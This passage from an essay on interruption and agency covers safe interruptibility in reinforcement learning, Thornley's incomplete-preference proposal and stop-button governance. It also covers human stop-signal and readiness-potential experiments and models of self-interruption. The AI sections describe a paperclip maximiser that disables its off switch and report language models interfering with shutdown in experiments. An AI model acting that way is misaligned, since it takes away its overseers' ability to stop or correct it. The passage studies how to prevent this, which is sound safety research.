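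Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, which means that even after many interruptions it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action often enough, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, though they can get closer and closer to certain over time. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. When somebody interrupts the robot, the update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one it had to take. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that any program can be made to follow orders when someone interrupts it, but that doing so may change what it learns.

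The Sarsa robot avoids interruptions and the Q-learning robot doesn't, although they have the same body, rewards and job. It would be strange to call the first more of an agent because of one term in its update equation. The Sarsa robot doesn't represent being stopped. It only has a low score for going outside, and it would have learned the same score if half the boxes outside had been empty.

The Q-learning robot's indifference also has a drawback. The robot behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it, so it can't plan around an interruption, even to make it go smoothly. Orseau and Armstrong mention scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. A good robot wouldn't resist these, but it would prepare for them, just as Maya doesn't start pouring boiling water at one minute to five if she's expecting a call at five. They think this may need a completely different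 solution.

### No preference about how long it runs

Deferring to a human works only if the agent wants what is best for her, which is hard to be sure of. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if it wants something different, such as to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. If it were going to run for ten days, it would prefer to make more paperclips in those ten days, but it wouldn't prefer ten days with many paperclips to one day with few.

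Having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. Suppose that Maya has no preference between tea and coffee, and picks one at random. If she valued them equally, adding a biscuit to the coffee would make her choose the coffee. But she may still pick at random, even though she would always take coffee with a biscuit over coffee without one. Philosophers call preferences like these incomplete. Thornley's agent would need a more extreme version, in which no added benefit, however large, could make it prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

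Thornley argues that with a few further conditions, such an agent ignores how its choices affect the probability of running for longer. Suppose that a robot will run for either one day or ten, and that disabling its off switch uses up the wire for one paperclip:

| What the robot does | Paperclips if it runs for one day | Paperclips if it runs for ten days | Chance of ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
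| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Disables the switch | 9 | 99 | 90% |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 paperclips if it leaves the switch alone and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 if it disables it, so it disables it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, 10 with 9 and 100 with 99, and leaves the switch alone because disabling it means fewer paperclips at each length. If disabling the switch used no wire, neither option would be better at any length, and the agent would have no reason to avoid disabling it.

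Thornley and colleagues have had good results training simple programs to choose in this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly picking lives of the same length. Doing the same with a much more capable system would be harder. Clark accepts that the argument for resistance doesn't apply to such an agent, because it assumes complete preferences, which the agent lacks. But the agent would still go to great lengths to make paperclips on any day it was running. If that doesn't count as having a goal, it is hard to see why the ordinary maximiser has one, since the two might do exactly the same things on any given day.

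In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers dispute whether the models were protecting a goal or had instructions that left it unclear whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. The warehouse robots suggest a third possibility, that training can produce a habit of avoiding interruptions in a system that has no view about them.

### Stop buttons

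Engineers don't have to settle these questions to be able to stop an AI system. An international group of researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 listed interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. The group advises building the controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that they work whatever the agent has concluded.

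Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, adds that a stop button is of little use unless somebody has the authority to press it and the knowledge to judge when. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may use it or on what evidence. He compares AI agents with railways, chemical plants and escalators. A passenger can stop an escalator immediately, but operators have to shut down a chemical plant in the right order, and a stop at one point on a railway affects trains elsewhere. An AI agent may be running in several places at once and may act to get round the stop.

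An escalator is very easy to interrupt, and it has no goals. So allowing interruption from outside doesn't show agency, any more than resisting it does. But Maya stopped herself when she saw the syringe, which an escalator can't do. Some researchers think this ability is much closer to what agency requires.

### Cancelling a movement

*Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* describes the stop-signal task, which psychologists use to study self-interruption. A person sees a series of arrows and presses the left or right button as fast as she can to match each one. On about a quarter of the trials, a tone or a cross follows the arrow after a varying delay, and she has to hold back the press she has already begun to prepare.

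The standard explanation is a race between two processes. According to *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, the arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts an independent "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does. A successful stop produces no movement to time, so researchers have to calculate how long the stop process took. Suppose the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow and a person still presses on 40% of those trials. On trials without a signal, 40% of her presses come within 450 milliseconds of the arrow. Since the stop process was too late to prevent the fastest 40% of presses, it must have finished about 450 milliseconds after the arrow, which is 200 milliseconds after the signal. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019) recommend a refined version of this calculation in *A consensus guide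 to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*.

In that task an arrow prompts the movement, whereas *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested movements that people start when they like. In the last second or so before such a movement, electrical activity measured at the scalp slowly builds up, which researchers call the readiness potential. If this buildup showed that the brain had already committed to moving, people would be unable to cancel the movement once the buildup had begun.

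In the experiment that *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes, people waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they wanted. They scored points if they pressed it before the light turned red. In the first phase, the red light came at random times. The researchers used recordings from that phase to train a computer to detect the readiness potential. In the second phase, the computer turned the light red when it detected that a person was about to move. In the third phase, the researchers told people that the computer was predicting them and asked them to be unpredictable.

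People could often cancel the press even after the readiness potential had begun, if the red light came at least 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If it came later, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* notes that this point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next. It also warns against building devices that act on the readiness potential directly, for instance to save a fraction of a second, because a person would lose the chance to change her mind.

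*Probing for Intentions* compares this with an earlier experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who put the point of no return at 130 milliseconds before the movement. Neither figure shows that the movement itself becomes unstoppable that early, because a person needs time to notice the signal and respond to it. In stop-signal tasks this often takes about 200 milliseconds in all. At that speed, a red light 150 milliseconds before the movement would come too late even if she could have stopped herself at the last moment. Experiments that measure force support this reading. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, a movement counted as begun when the force on a sensor fell below a certain level. On some trials the force started to fall but didn't reach that level, so people had stopped a movement that was already partly under way.

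When someone holds back her foot because the light has turned red, she interrupts the movement but keeps her goal of scoring points. She stops because she still wants points and pressing now would not score any.

But the ability to cancel isn't enough for agency either. Lift doors stop closing and open again when something blocks a beam of light, and one could describe this as a race between closing and stopping. The doors stop for only one sort of reason, whereas Maya will put the kettle down if she sees there is no milk, smells gas, hears the baby cry or remembers that she has given up caffeine. This range of reasons matters here as it did in Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. The stop-signal task can't measure that range, because everyone who does it has the same reason to stop every time.

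### Committing for longer

Lloyd and Dayan (2018) show in *Interrupting behaviour* that the ability to interrupt oneself can make longer commitments worthwhile, even though an intention that anything could interrupt would seem to lack the stability that Bratman required.

Their simplest model is of a rat that feeds in the open while a hawk may be on its way. In each unit of time, the hawk arrives with probability 0.01 and then stays. The rat has three options:

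- **Feed:** gain 1 unit of reward, but get only poor information about whether the hawk has come.
- **Assess:** gain nothing, but get better information.
- **Escape:** gain nothing and end the episode safely.

If the hawk is there, it catches the rat with probability 0.1 in each unit of time, and the rat loses 100 if caught. So feeding beside the hawk loses the rat an average of 10 in each unit of time, ten times what the food is worth. The rat also chooses how long to commit to each action, and it may incur a small penalty for every decision.

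When decisions carry no penalty, the best policy is to decide again as often as possible. When each carries a penalty of 0.01 and the rat can't interrupt itself, the best policy is almost the same, because a long commitment is too dangerous. If the rat fed for 20 units of time without a break, there would be an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of the hawk arriving before it finished. But if the rat can interrupt itself when it becomes suspicious enough, the best policy is to commit to feeding, or to assessing, for the longest time available and make a new decision only when it needs to.

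Lloyd and Dayan also built a fuller model in which the rat has a refuge, the hawk comes and goes, and the food varies in quality. In one six-minute run, they gave the same signs of possible danger to a rat that could interrupt itself and one that couldn't. The rat that couldn't interrupt itself fled to the refuge and rested there. The other was able to stay with its task for longer because it could stop to check, find no hawk, and go on feeding.

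This helps to explain how Maya's intention to make tea can be stable without being rigid. She doesn't keep asking herself whether she still wants tea, but she will stop if she smells smoke. A person who couldn't be interrupted this way would have to reconsider constantly or risk missing a fire.

A simple rule, under which the rat stops when its estimate of the danger passes a threshold, did nearly as well as the best possible policy. Lloyd and Dayan point out that computers use interrupts for the same purpose, so that a processor doesn't have to keep checking whether somebody has pressed a key. They think this kind of interruption is probably distinct from the one in stop-signal tasks, which cancels a single movement and involves different parts of the brain. Their model shows that an agent with limited time to think has a good reason to be interruptible. It doesn't show that every agent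 must be interruptible, or that real rats work this way, since the rat it describes is ideal.

### Holding still

Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026), in *The Sensation Modulating Network*, make the stronger claim that a body must be able to halt in order to direct itself at an object at all, as Maya does when she attends to the cup in front of her. They call this capacity haltability.

Nagarjuna and Karnam treat halting as an activity. Muscles work in opposed pairs, such as the biceps, which bends the elbow, and the triceps, which straightens it. When Maya pauses with the full kettle over the cup to check that the teabag is in, both muscles are pulling and their forces balance. Nagarjuna and Karnam argue that a body can hold a position because opposed muscles can be active at once, that holding a position makes attention possible, and that attention allows the body to be directed at something. They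 argue that a body without gaps in its action could never keep an object available as something to break off from and return to. They claim only that directedness requires the capacity to halt, not that this capacity produces experience.

They have also simulated very simple bodies, the smallest with three segments and two joints. In one experiment, their model took between 121 and 172 milliseconds to resume, while a comparison model took 311. Resuming faster is an advantage, but a body could restart quickly without being directed at anything.

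The step from holding still to attending needs the most support. Someone almost completely paralysed can follow a conversation closely, though she can't hold her arm in the air. Nagarjuna and Karnam could reply that opposed processes exist at every level of the body, including the nervous system, so she is still halting something. That may be right, but the more kinds of balance count as halting, the less the claim rules out. A robot arm can also hold a kettle still with two opposed motors. Nagarjuna and Karnam would say that the arm doesn't qualify if its target position comes from outside, whereas a living body contains its own opposing process and depends on it to survive. But that reply relies largely on self-maintenance, which Barandiaran and colleagues had already made a condition of agency, so it is less clear what halting adds.

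Their idea does show how halting differs from being switched off. If someone unplugs a robot that is holding a kettle still, its motors stop pulling and the kettle may drop. If Maya faints while checking the cup, she drops her kettle too. In both cases, the interruption ends the halt along with everything else they were doing.

An agent also doesn't have to be able to halt at every moment. Rosenblueth and colleagues' snake can't correct its strike once it has begun, but it can lie still and watch the frog beforehand. The people in Schultze-Kraft's experiment couldn't hold back their feet if the light turned red in the last fifth of a second before they moved, but they still pressed the button intentionally. If the ability to halt is part of agency, an agent must have it over the course of what it does. Maya, for example, is free to stop pouring even if she can't stop any single splash of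 water once it has begun.
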